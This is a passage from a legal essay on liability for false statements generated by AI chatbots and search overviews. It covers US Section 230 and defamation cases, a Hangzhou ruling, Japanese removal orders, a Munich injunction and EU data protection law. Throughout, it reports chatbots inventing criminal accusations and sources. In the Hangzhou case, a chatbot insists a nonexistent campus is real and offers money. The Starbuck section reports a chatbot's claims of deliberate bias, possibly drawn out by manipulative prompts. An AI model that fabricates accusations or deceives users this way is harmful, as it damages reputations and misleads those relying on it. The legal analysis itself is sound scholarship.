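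Seeborg let the investors' case proceed on the basis that Meta did know. He thought the advertisements were so ridiculous that a jury could infer knowledge from their passing Meta's review. Meta replied that software had done most of the reviewing, which he found "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. Tushnet's blog and Goldman both criticise this passage. A program's approval of an advertisement doesn't show that anyone noticed it was ridiculous, and the judge did not explain when a company should count as knowing what its software has processed.

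### What remains of Bouck

On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* after all. A 1998 federal statute bars most state-law class actions over false statements connected with the purchase of securities. Meta argued that the investors had escaped Section 230 by attributing some of the false statements to Meta, and that this brought their suit under the statute. Seeborg agreed that the statute applied if the statements had mattered to the purchases, and found that the claims failed anyway if they had not. On 17 July a second judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason.

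The June ruling did not withdraw anything Seeborg wrote in March about Section 230, so lawyers can still cite the March reasoning. It was never strong authority, because a trial judge's opinion binds no other judge, even in the same court, and the investors' allegations will now never be tested against evidence. If the investors appeal, the Ninth Circuit can decide the case under securities law without addressing generative AI. A defamation claimant could use the March reasoning without facing the same obstacle, because a claim over a false statement about Dora Quill would not depend on anyone having bought shares because of it.

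It has already affected, or at least fits, how lawyers present these disputes. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage when claimants allege that an AI tool contributed to the content. Four days after the June dismissal, Meta asked a court in Washington, D.C., to throw out a consumer group's suit over scam advertisements. Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) emphasised that the group did not allege that Meta had created any of the advertisements "or contributed to their deceptiveness".

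*Forrest* is ongoing and may produce the first real findings about what such tools add, though the case has shown that this evidence can be difficult to get. On 10 August 2026 the judge found that Meta had been grossly negligent in failing to keep data about how its systems had optimised the scam advertisements. He wrote that any reasonable social media company would know that such tools were central to whether Section 230 applied. Where an advertisement's delivery records are incomplete, the court will now infer that the version people saw included every optimisation Meta's systems created for it.

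The same problem would arise with a chatbot. To show that an answer was a faithful summary, a company needs a record of which pages the system retrieved and what it wrote from them. Crowell & Moring advises companies to label AI output and document how it derives from users' own speech. If the model composed an answer from its training alone, there is no such record, and the company would struggle to prove that someone else provided the answer.

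### Why the chatbot cases have not answered the question

In the leading cases about chatbots' answers, companies could have argued that Section 230 protected them but chose other arguments. Google did not raise Section 230 in *Starbuck*, and the opinion does not discuss it. OpenAI won *Walters* on ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that avoiding Section 230 was deliberate, since OpenAI did not need its protection and had no reason to risk a damaging ruling.

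Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, defended a lawsuit over a teenager's death by invoking the First Amendment rather than Section 230. That defense is awkward to combine with a claim that somebody else provided the words. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the chatbot was a defective product. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of the claims to continue but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

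The company had compared its chatbots to older media that the First Amendment protects. Conway thought the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. According to the First Amendment centre at MTSU, she limited that statement to "this stage" of the case and accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbots produce. Some headlines misreported her statement as a ruling that chatbots have no free speech protection.

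Even a firm ruling that the output was not speech would not have decided whether Section 230 applied, because the statute protects services for "information", and text can be information whether or not the First Amendment protects it. Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on Garcia's side, told Nolan that the company's failure to invoke Section 230 was a kind of recognition that it probably doesn't work for chatbots. That is a reasonable guess about what the company's lawyers thought, but it comes from an opponent, and the court did not rule on the defence because nobody raised it. No appeals court will now review Conway's order, because the parties settled on 7 January 2026, according to an online tracker of AI speech cases.

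Newer suits have not yet settled whether Section 230 covers generated text. A woman whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that the complaint anticipates a Section 230 defence. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has since responded to the motion with arguments about the First Amendment. In another case, a federal court refused to dismiss or pause a family's suit over a murder and suicide that ChatGPT had allegedly provoked. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*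 explains that OpenAI's motion was about a parallel case in the state courts, so the ruling was not a loss on the merits.

The suits against xAI could raise the question more directly. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test how far Section 230 goes. A user supplied each photograph and presumably asked for the change, so xAI can argue that the idea was the user's. But the sexual imagery makes the picture unlawful, and Grok allegedly produced it. Under the material contribution test, this case looks worse for xAI than *Bouck* did for the defendant, because the scammers in *Bouck* wrote part of the fraud themselves.

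So far the parties have fought over where to hold the trial. xAI has asked a judge in San José to halt a proposed class action over such images while it seeks to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In July a judge in New York refused to delay the transfer of a separate suit to Texas. The location matters because judges in Texas follow a different appeals court and would not be bound by *Roommates.com*.

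### The bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the question by amending the statute. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the protection. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. According to Nolan, Hawley has since argued for repealing Section 230 altogether. Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no federal legislation on the question had emerged.

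Brown calls a blanket exclusion "a big mistake", arguing that responsibility depends on the application, the safeguards and what the user did, and that smaller companies might withdraw useful products. The concern about smaller companies is easy to exaggerate, because a company without Section 230 still has the defences that OpenAI used against Walters, though a small one may struggle to pay for the longer lawsuit.

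The first concern is stronger, and the 2023 bill illustrates it. The bill would have applied whenever the conduct behind a claim involved a service's use of generative AI, however minor. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California held that a platform does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. Such a platform writes nothing about anybody, but the bill might have exposed it to suits over its users' posts. The bill would also have treated an exact quotation in a chatbot's answer the same as a criminal conviction the chatbot made up.

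Miers would prefer a new immunity designed for generative AI, whose output has mixed authorship. She finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Her argument fits the case of the man with a grudge who manipulates a chatbot into calling Quill a fraudster. It would not help a company whose system makes the accusation, without being asked for it, to a recruiter who had no reason to get around the safeguards.

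## Fault, warnings and notice

Even if Section 230 does not cover a criminal conviction that a chatbot invented, Dora Quill has to prove fault before an American court will award her damages. Fault depends on what somebody knew or should have known about the statement, and judges developed the rules for publishers that had reporters and editors. The chatbot produced the sentence about Quill only when the recruiter asked, so nobody at the company read it before the recruiter did. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* calls fault the largest obstacle for claimants in these cases.

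### Where a claimant can look for fault

A private individual usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care. Since no employee could have checked the sentence, the negligence has to be in how the company designed, tested or released the system. In *Walters* the judge refused to treat releasing a fallible chatbot as negligent in itself.

A claimant would do better to identify a specific precaution that the company could easily have taken and that would have prevented the statement. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, for example, a summary in Microsoft's search engine Bing described Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, then continued with "However" and the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. A careful developer might have made the system check that two pages concern the same person before combining them, especially when one mentions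 a crime. The court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling. Quinn Emanuel expects developers to answer arguments about missing precautions by showing that their safeguards match the rest of the industry's.

A complaint gives the claimant further evidence of fault, because somebody at the company now knows about the falsehood. Courts typically measure fault at the time of publication, so a letter that reaches a newspaper after it has printed a story doesn't prove what the editor knew beforehand. But a chatbot may repeat the accusation to a new user after the complaint arrives, and the complaint can then show what the company knew before the later answer. Notice is therefore potentially more useful against a chatbot company than against a printed newspaper, although the later answer may contain a different accusation.

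Public figures have the hardest task, because they must prove actual malice. When the defendant is a company, Delaware's courts require the claimant to prove that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. At a newspaper, these are usually the writer and the editor. At an AI company, they could be engineers, the staff who set safety policy or the lawyers who handle complaints. The rule also seems to prevent a claimant from combining the knowledge of a lawyer who read the complaint with the power of an engineer who never heard about it.

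Warnings to users can count for or against the company. They show that it took some care, and also that it knew some answers would be false, though under *Walters* this general knowledge does not prove fault. In a defamation case, a warning under the text box also reaches the user rather than the person defamed. The recruiter can read it and check the answer, but Quill may not know there is an answer to check. The warning protects her only if it makes the recruiter doubt the answer.

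### Starbuck v. Google

The Delaware case is the best example of how a claimant might use notice to prove actual malice. In December 2023 Robby Starbuck learned that Bard, an early Google chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. When asked, it also gave arguments for executing him. He complained on X on 13 December, tagging Google, its chief executive and a senior scientist, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google combined Bard with its newer Gemini system in February 2024, and Starbuck complained publicly again two weeks later. The employee then wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received further complaints from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. These facts come from Starbuck's complaint to the court, which Judge Adams had to accept as true when she ruled on 24 July 2026.

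The 22 outputs in the lawsuit date from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, that a court had convicted him of violating a restraining order, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck alleges that the system also invented sources for its claims. Google did not contend that any of the outputs were true. Bard's statements are not among the 22, although Claims Journal reported that the ruling lets Starbuck sue over them. The judge considered them as possible evidence of what Google knew.

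Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, because he had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. Adams held that the complaint alleged enough. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the outputs, and that two other people had approached him about answers from Google's AI. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed that he had taken part in the riot. Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams held that he did not have to name the recipients yet, because otherwise people suing over a mass publication would have to investigate its readers before the court process for gathering evidence had begun. Starbuck's lawyer accepted at the hearing that the two people would eventually have to be named and questioned, and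 that this was "probably our problem at that stage".

Google also argued that Starbuck had "elicited" at least some of the outputs himself, and that this would defeat a defamation claim. Mind Matters (2025), an online magazine, ridicules the argument as blaming a person for asking the wrong question. The argument has more merit when Starbuck was the only reader, because in defamation law a statement that reaches only its subject has not been published. But it doesn't help Google with answers that other people received.

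Google cited its warnings to users, and *Walters*, to dispute both publication and malice. Adams declined to consider the warnings yet because Starbuck had not mentioned them in his complaint and nothing before her established which users had seen which wording, whereas the judge in *Walters* knew what Riehl had seen. On malice, Adams also pointed out that Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product could produce falsehoods in general, while Starbuck alleges that Google knew about the falsehoods concerning him and designed the system to produce them. Google cited no case on how a warning affects a claim that the company intended the false statements.

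Google also objected, on malice, that Starbuck had not said what his letters contained, had sent them to the legal department rather than the engineers, and had not explained what Google could have done about the problem. It added that the complaints on X concerned Bard, an older system. Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same accusations and had reached people who could have acted but did nothing. She knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to notify the engineers directly, and observed that running such a system is "certainly a team effort". She also noted that Google had combined Bard with Gemini, so the two might share the same defect.

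The letters are Starbuck's best evidence, but the second arrived two days before the first of the 22 outputs. It could have identified the accusations in those outputs only if the system had already produced similar ones. That is harder to believe of the shooting accusation, which he dates to October. A letter stating that he had no criminal record might still have given Google reason to doubt later answers about convictions. But actual malice concerns the particular statement, so a court will have to decide how general a complaint can be and still prove that Google knew, or strongly suspected, that a later answer was false.

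Adams also counted the invented sources in Starbuck's favour, because courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of malice. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to a language model. A reporter who makes up a source knows it, but when a model generates a false one, perhaps nobody at the company knows. The fabrication is better evidence of a defect in the system than of malice, and might support a negligence claim.

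On damages, Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not described any specific harm to his reputation. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Starbuck's account of emotional distress was enough even under Tennessee law. Starbuck described fearing an attack on his family. The assassination of another political commentator, Charlie Kirk, had made this fear worse, and police had arrested someone for threatening to kill Starbuck.

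Starbuck had already tried the argument about notice against Meta. According to Fortune, he discovered the false claim about the riot in August 2024, when a Harley-Davidson dealership unhappy with his campaign against the company's diversity policies posted a screenshot from Meta's AI. He sued in 2025, alleging that Meta had ignored repeated complaints. The case settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The settlement may show that ignored complaints give a claimant some leverage, but it left the legal question open.

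### What the chatbot generated about Google

Two of Starbuck's allegations, about the number of users and about bias, rely on what the chatbot said about itself. It said it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google objected that Starbuck was trusting a system he accuses of habitual falsehood, and suggested that he had used manipulative prompts to get the answer about bias.

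Adams reasoned that the statement about the number could be accurate only if the system tracked which users receive which information and had counted the false answers correctly. The statement about bias could be accurate only if the system could examine its own design, recognise a deliberate intention to defame people like Starbuck and report it accurately. She thought all of this possible, since nobody had yet produced evidence about what the system could do. In her view, rejecting the statements would mean inferring that the AI "never told the truth".

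That last step overstates what Google needed to show. A chatbot can be right about many things and still lack the information needed to answer a particular question. A language model doesn't normally have a record of other users' conversations unless the company has connected it to one, and its training doesn't give it reliable knowledge of its developers' motives. A model can invent an exact figure like 2,843,917 as easily as the date of a conviction, even though the figure looks like it came from a database. It may also repeat as fact an accusation in the user's question.

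Adams could have accepted that the chatbot generated these sentences without inferring that they were true. As she noted, Delaware's rules require judges to draw reasonable inferences for the claimant, but not unreasonable ones. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls the theory "sensational", as Adams had. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer) notes that Delaware's rules for complaints are unusually permissive. A federal judge, who has to ask whether an allegation is plausible, might well have demanded some independent support for the chatbot's statements.

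The number matters more to the ruling than the bias. Adams described it as the necessary link between the 22 outputs and people who might have read them, whereas on malice she also had the notices. The number should also be easier to check, because Google may have records of who received which answers, and the prompts should show how Starbuck obtained the admission. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reported that when Starbuck sued, a Google spokesman said a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. That could explain the chatbot's admissions against Google as well as its accusations against Starbuck.

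### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, has a more conventional case over a Google AI Overview that described a nonexistent lawsuit. The company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes its claim as much stronger than earlier ones for these reasons. The case is named *LTL LED v. Google*, using the company's legal name.

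Employees found the overview on or around 2 September 2024. It cited "recent news reports" for the supposed lawsuit by the state's attorney general. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes the full complaint, describes the four pages that Google listed as sources. Two were the attorney general's April 2022 announcement of a lawsuit against other solar businesses and a local news report about that lawsuit, and neither mentioned Wolf River. The other two were a newspaper article about hidden fees and a customer review. The complaint denies less about what these two pages contained, so Google may be able to find a source for some of the criticism, but Wolf River says there is none for the lawsuit.

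Other searches produced different versions. In one, the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022, and in another he had sued it in March 2024 as a lender, although the company doesn't lend money. Google also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed only the company's name. By February 2025 a Reddit user was repeating the accusation. A later overview could cite such a post, and Google could then argue that somebody else had provided the information.

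The complaint lists customers who, between 3 and 11 March 2025, cancelled contracts or refused offers worth about $390,000 in total. One ended a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the statements were false. A non-profit organisation withdrew from two projects because of "several lawsuits in the last year" involving the attorney general's office. This is unusually direct evidence that readers believed the text and acted on it, and Walters had no such evidence.

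Wolf River's larger figures go far beyond the listed contracts. A letter delivered with the complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It might seek presumed damages to cover part of the difference. But Quinn Emanuel warns that even a private claimant may have to prove actual malice to get presumed damages if the statement involves a matter of public concern. Wolf River could therefore recover its documented losses by proving negligence but, like Starbuck, have to prove actual malice to get more.

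Wolf River's complaint alleges that Google published the statements knowingly and maliciously. Negligence looks more promising, because two of the four cited pages did not contain the company's name. A program could presumably have checked the pages for the name before the overview appeared, but Wolf River would still need evidence that a reasonable company would have used such a check and that it would have prevented the false statement.

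No court appears to have ruled on any of this yet. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court in June 2025. The case qualified because the parties came from different states and more than $75,000 was at stake, but Google had only 30 days to move it after learning that it qualified. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the letter about the $24.7 million had started that period in March, and sent the case back to the Minnesota state court.

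### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese court has gone further than the American courts in explaining what reasonable care by a chatbot provider involves, though not in a defamation case. On 29 June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a college, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. According to the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026), it acknowledged the error only after he entered the college's admissions information, and then recommended that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

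The court dismissed his claim. It held that the offer of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment of its own and the company had not used it to communicate one. Liang also could not reasonably rely on the offer, given how such systems produce text. Adams gave weight to a chatbot's statements about Google, but the rulings do not conflict, because Adams had to decide whether a sentence might be evidence of a fact, while the judges in Hangzhou had to decide whether the company had promised something.

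The court then applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code. It rejected the stricter liability that manufacturers face for defective products, reasoning that generative AI is a service without the stable, testable qualities of a product. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a note by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, lists the duties the judges identified. A provider must review illegal and harmful content more strictly, but does not have to guarantee that every answer is accurate. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong. It must also use the industry's standard technical measures to be at least as reliable as the market average, with higher requirements for services such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

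The company met these duties. It displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and it provided evidence of its technical safeguards. Liang had also suffered no actual harm. 浙江法治报's *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026) reported that neither side appealed.

This confirms that the court applied a fault standard, but its approach to warnings would suit Quill less well. Liang was the user, so the company could warn the person it might mislead. He could also check the answer, and did. A false claim that someone had a conviction would harm a person outside the conversation. The duty to reach an average level of reliability is easier to apply to Quill, and it resembles the defence that Quinn Emanuel recommends to American developers. Its weakness is that an entire industry may neglect a simple precaution, and the average provider would then not be at fault.

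Liang's corrections did not amount to notice in the usual sense either. He made them to the chatbot, and a correction entered in a conversation doesn't necessarily reach anyone at the company. A claimant who wants to prove knowledge should complain to the company directly.

### What a complaint changes

In Germany, a complaint can create a duty to act, as it did for autocomplete. A claimant seeking an injunction there does not have to show what any particular employee believed. In the Australian search cases, the search engine could no longer rely on the defence of innocent dissemination after a complaint. That defence may not be available for generated text, even before a complaint.

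In American defamation law, a complaint is only evidence that can help prove the company knew a later answer was false. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, and if Section 230 applies, the complaint makes no difference. The duties that the Hangzhou court described apply even if nobody has complained.

The Munich publishers sent their first complaint to an address where Google did not process complaints. For the injunction, it was enough that Google had received a specific complaint and that the overview had stayed up. In Delaware, a public figure in the same position might have to find out who read the email, whether that person was responsible for the system's answers, and what they thought of it. A private claimant such as Quill would have an easier route, because she could argue that a company is negligent if it lets complaints go unread.

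## What a court can order

Most people who find a false statement about themselves want it removed, which damages alone don't achieve. In Japan, disputes over search engines have mainly been about removal. Claimants there usually ask for a provisional order because it is faster than a full lawsuit and a court can enforce it with financial penalties.

### Suggestions and search results in Japan

Google's search suggestions for an unnamed man's name linked him to crimes he had not committed. Out-Law News reported that he blamed the suggestions for the loss of his job and for later rejections by employers. In March 2012 the Tokyo District Court provisionally ordered Google to remove the terms, but Google refused. According to AFP's *Google mulls Japan court order to tweak auto-complete* (2012), the man's lawyer said Google maintained that Japanese law did not apply to its American headquarters.

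On 15 April 2013 the same court made a permanent order and awarded the man 300,000 yen (about $3,100) for mental anguish. AFP's *Japan court tells Google to stop autocomplete words* (2013) noted that the court could not force Google to comply, because the search functions were not based in Japan. The Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment in January 2014, according to the website Japan Subculture Research Center. The website reported only the outcome, so the reversal is weak evidence of how Japanese law treats suggestions.

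Japanese judges also disagreed about ordinary search results. The lawyer 森 (2015) compares several of their rulings in *検索結果の削除に関する裁判例*. In 2010 a Tokyo court refused to remove results that called a doctor a sex offender. It would have ordered removal only if all or most of the linked page was plainly unlawful and the operator had ignored a complaint about it. In August 2014 a Kyoto court went further and held that Yahoo! Japan had not stated anything about a man's arrest, since its system had merely extracted text from other websites. Six months later, the appeal judges in Osaka disagreed and treated the snippet as Yahoo! Japan's own display, but found that it was not defamatory.

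In October 2014 a Tokyo court became the first in Japan to order the removal of search results. The claimant objected to 237 results that suggested he was involved in crime, and the judge ordered Google to remove 122 of them. Google argued that the claimant should complain to the websites instead, but the judge said the titles and snippets themselves violated his rights (水野 2016, *個人情報保護の為の検索結果に対する削除権*). In the man's case against Yahoo, the same judge ordered the removal of only 11 of more than 40 results, because Yahoo had found magazine interviews in which the claimant discussed his senior position in a criminal group.

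The Supreme Court of Japan's *Decision concerning a case in which a person can demand a search* set a test on 31 January 2017. Police had arrested a man in November 2011 for paying for child prostitution, and he was fined the following month. Searches for his name and prefecture still returned reports of the arrest. According to Stanford CIS's *WILMap*, a court in Saitama had ordered Google to remove them, citing a "right to be forgotten", but the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision.

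Japan's Supreme Court held that search results are the provider's own expression. Google's program works automatically, but its designers built it to return results that fit Google's policy. In Victoria, Justice Beach had used much the same reasoning to support treating Google as a publisher. In Japan the reasoning helped Google, because it meant that an order to remove results restricts Google's expression. The judges added that such an order also interferes with the search engine's role in helping people find and distribute information online.

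A court must compare the person's interest in keeping a fact private with the reasons for showing it. The judges listed the nature of the fact, how widely the results spread it, the harm to the person, and the person's social position and influence. They also listed the purpose of the article, whether it needed to mention the fact, and how social circumstances had changed since its publication. Google has to remove a result only if it is "apparent" that the interest in privacy is greater, so the result stays if the two sides are about equal.

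The man lost, although he had a wife, a child and a job and had not reoffended for some time. The judges considered child prostitution a continuing matter of public concern, and thought few people would see the results because a user had to enter both his name and his prefecture. 成原 (2020), in *検索エンジンをめぐる表現の自由と人格権*, describes the decision as adapting Japan's older case law on privacy and free expression to search engines. Stanford CIS expected removal to become more difficult, but in a later case a court ordered Google to remove five of 19 results about an arrest. It refused the claimant's request for 1.3 million yen in damages.

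### The Japanese test and a false sentence

The Supreme Court case concerned a true fact that a man wanted to keep private. "Dora Quill was convicted of fraud in 2019" is false, so a Japanese court would probably treat it mainly as defamation. As 森 summarises that law, a damaging statement is lawful if it concerns a matter of public interest, serves the public good, and is either true or the product of proper research. A chatbot provider could not show that the sentence was true, and it would struggle to present the model's prediction of likely words as research. It might have a better argument if the system had retrieved a reliable newspaper report that turned out to be wrong.

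A judge might still adopt the requirement that the claimant's interest must clearly prevail, because the Supreme Court based it partly on what search engines do for the public. That reason is weaker for generated text, as LG München I recognised for AI Overviews. If a chatbot stops calling Quill a criminal, every page about her remains available.

Even if the requirement applied, Quill should meet it once she proved that she had no conviction, because it is hard to think of a legitimate interest in telling people that she had one. She would have more difficulty with "Quill cheated a client", because a judge can't check that against court records. In a provisional case she would have to show quickly and clearly that it was false, and a threshold designed for true facts could leave the accusation in place for years.

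The provider could also argue that only one person received the answer, much as the Supreme Court relied on the narrow search terms. But if that person was a recruiter deciding whether to hire Quill, the size of the audience is a poor measure of the harm.

### Why generated text is harder to remove

A search engine can stop showing "Dora Quill fraud" by adding the phrase to a list of blocked suggestions. This can fail. In Cologne, Google's old suggestions came back when the user typed one more letter. But suggestions are short, and the company can test the obvious variants.

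A language model composes a new answer each time, so there is no stored answer about Quill to delete. The conviction might reappear as a mention of a prison sentence or of a ban from practising after a fraud trial, or it might reappear in Portuguese. The company can intervene at several points, but each method misses different cases.

The crudest method is to block the name. A simple program stops any answer that contains "Dora Quill", however the model phrases the accusation. In late 2024 ChatGPT users found that it broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been in prison. Such a filter is easy to add and works immediately, but it also blocks every true statement that names Quill, including the dates of her lectures, and every statement that names anyone else called Dora Quill.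 If the filter also stops summaries of pages that mention her, anyone could prevent a chatbot from summarising a page by hiding her name in it. The filter also doesn't work if the user asks about "the accountant who lectures on fraud in Leeds" and the answer doesn't name her.

A more selective filter could use a second model to check whether a draft answer that mentions Quill states or implies that she committed a crime, and withhold the answer if it does. This catches most rewordings of the accusation without blocking answers about her lectures. It takes extra computing, though not much if the filter runs only when her name appears. The filter will sometimes block a correct sentence such as "Quill has never been convicted of fraud", or a true report about a different Dora Quill, and it will sometimes miss an insinuation. Chatbots also usually display an answer while the model is still writing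 it, so the company must either delay the text until the filter has checked it or withdraw it after the user has seen part of the accusation.

If the system searches the web before answering, the company can stop it from using a blog that makes the false claim, or give the model a verified note stating that the accountant has no convictions. This is probably the best remedy when a source is wrong. It is less useful when the system has misread accurate sources, as in the Munich case, where removing the law firm's warning to consumers would have deprived readers of correct information about another company. A note can also remind readers of the accusation. Google's later warning not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company still mentioned the two together. New sources can also repeat the false claim, as a Reddit post did in the case of Wolf River Electric.

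Retraining is often not the most complete solution. A model stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, and no single number corresponds to Quill's supposed conviction. The company could delete a false article from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but for a leading model this takes months and costs a great deal of money. If no article ever mentioned a conviction, there is nothing to delete, and the new model might invent one too. Training the existing model a little further on correct answers about Quill is much cheaper. This can reduce the error, but it may return when somebody asks in an unusual way, and the extra training may affect answers about other people. The company also has to repeat the work, or at least the tests, whenever it releases a new model.

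A company would probably combine a filter with a correction to its sources and leave retraining for errors that affect many people. A court should be cautious about prescribing the method, since the best choice depends on where the error came from, and usually only the company can find that out. It makes more sense to order a result and require the company to explain what it has done. But the company can guarantee that result only if its system produces nothing about Quill, so the wording of the order is important.

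### How the Munich order draws the boundary

The Munich judges prohibited Google from making or spreading eight listed claims about the publishing house and seven about the related company, but did not tell it how to change its system. The claims included accusations of luring customers into subscription traps, changing names to avoid identification and demanding payment from people who had already paid. The words "wie nachfolgend dargestellt" ("as shown below") and copies of the AI Overviews followed each list. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of its managers for up to six months, for each breach.

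The lists describe the accusations in general terms, while the copies tie the order to particular texts. The judges thought the copies made the order's scope clear enough without a search query. Attaching a copy works for a newspaper article, which stays the same, but less well for an AI overview, whose text may change from one day to the next.

Suppose Google's next overview reads, "Customers have reported that the publisher's subscriptions are hard to recognise as such." German courts generally extend an injunction to statements that have the same meaning in different words, so Google couldn't avoid the injunction just by changing a verb. But the new statement is milder, and it reports complaints instead of asserting a practice. The publishers might need a new ruling, and the overview could change again before they got one.

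Google argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition because a machine-learning revision had changed the text. The judges accepted that the original overviews were not appearing, but still granted the injunction. Google had not formally promised to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and by its own account its algorithms might produce them again. If a changed answer were enough to end a case, a company could avoid nearly every injunction over generated text by waiting for the system to write something else.

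It also requires Google to prevent something that it can't entirely rule out. But when enforcing the order, a German court may fine the company only if it was at fault. If an accusation reappears, the court would have to consider whether Google took reasonable precautions. Google might avoid a fine if a well-designed filter failed once, but probably not if it had relied on the model to improve by itself.

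The judges rejected two parts of the application. The publishers wanted to stop the claim that they worked with a particular debt collection company. Using such a company is not very damaging to a business, so the publishers had to show that the claim was untrue, and their affidavit did not mention the claim. They also wanted to stop the suggestion that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that statement, though a reader might have concluded it. The judges refused to prohibit an opinion that readers formed for themselves, because otherwise a speaker would have to anticipate and reject every possible conclusion.

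The German order also applies outside Germany. The judges reasoned that courts in other EU countries have to recognise it, which gives it a much wider reach than the Tokyo order that Google ignored in 2012.

An American judge would have less freedom to make an order like this. American courts traditionally refused to prohibit defamatory speech in advance and left the claimant to seek damages. Many now allow an injunction, but normally only after a final judgment that a specific statement is false and defamatory, and only against repeating that statement. An affidavit and a hearing before trial would rarely be enough. A narrower order also makes it easier for a model to repeat the accusation in words the order doesn't cover.

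### The data protection route

People in the EU can also use data protection law, which doesn't require them to prove defamation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation that controls personal data to keep it accurate. People can ask the organisation to correct false data about them and, in some circumstances, to delete it. If it refuses, they can complain free of charge to a public authority or go to court.

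This route became important for search engines in 2014 with *Google Spain*, decided under an earlier EU law. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* had printed two official notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property, which the authorities had seized because he owed social security contributions. He later paid the debt, but more than ten years afterwards a search for his name still led to the notices. Spain's data protection authority ordered Google to remove the links, but refused to make the newspaper remove the notices because a ministry had ordered their publication.

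The EU Court of Justice agreed that Google was responsible under data protection law for its own processing, separately from the newspaper. It reasoned that a search for someone's name gives the user a structured overview of that person that would otherwise be very hard to assemble. The person's rights therefore generally outweigh the search engine's commercial interests and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for their name, although the balance depends on the information and the person. 水野 notes that the person doesn't have to prove harm, and that the page can still appear in searches for other terms.

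In *Google Spain* the judges started from a presumption in the individual's favour, whereas the Supreme Court of Japan requires the individual's interest to be clearly greater. Data protection law also offered less help in Japan, because it was doubtful whether a search engine's data brought it under the statute. Claimants therefore relied on their general personality rights.

*Google Spain* concerned old but accurate information. The EU Court of Justice dealt with allegedly false information in December 2022, in case C-460/20. Two managers of an investment group wanted Google to remove links to articles that criticised the group's business model. The court held that a search engine must remove a link if the person requesting removal provides evidence that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. That person doesn't first need a judgment against the website.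 But the search engine doesn't have to investigate the facts itself, and if the evidence doesn't make the inaccuracy obvious, it can leave the link in place until a court decides.

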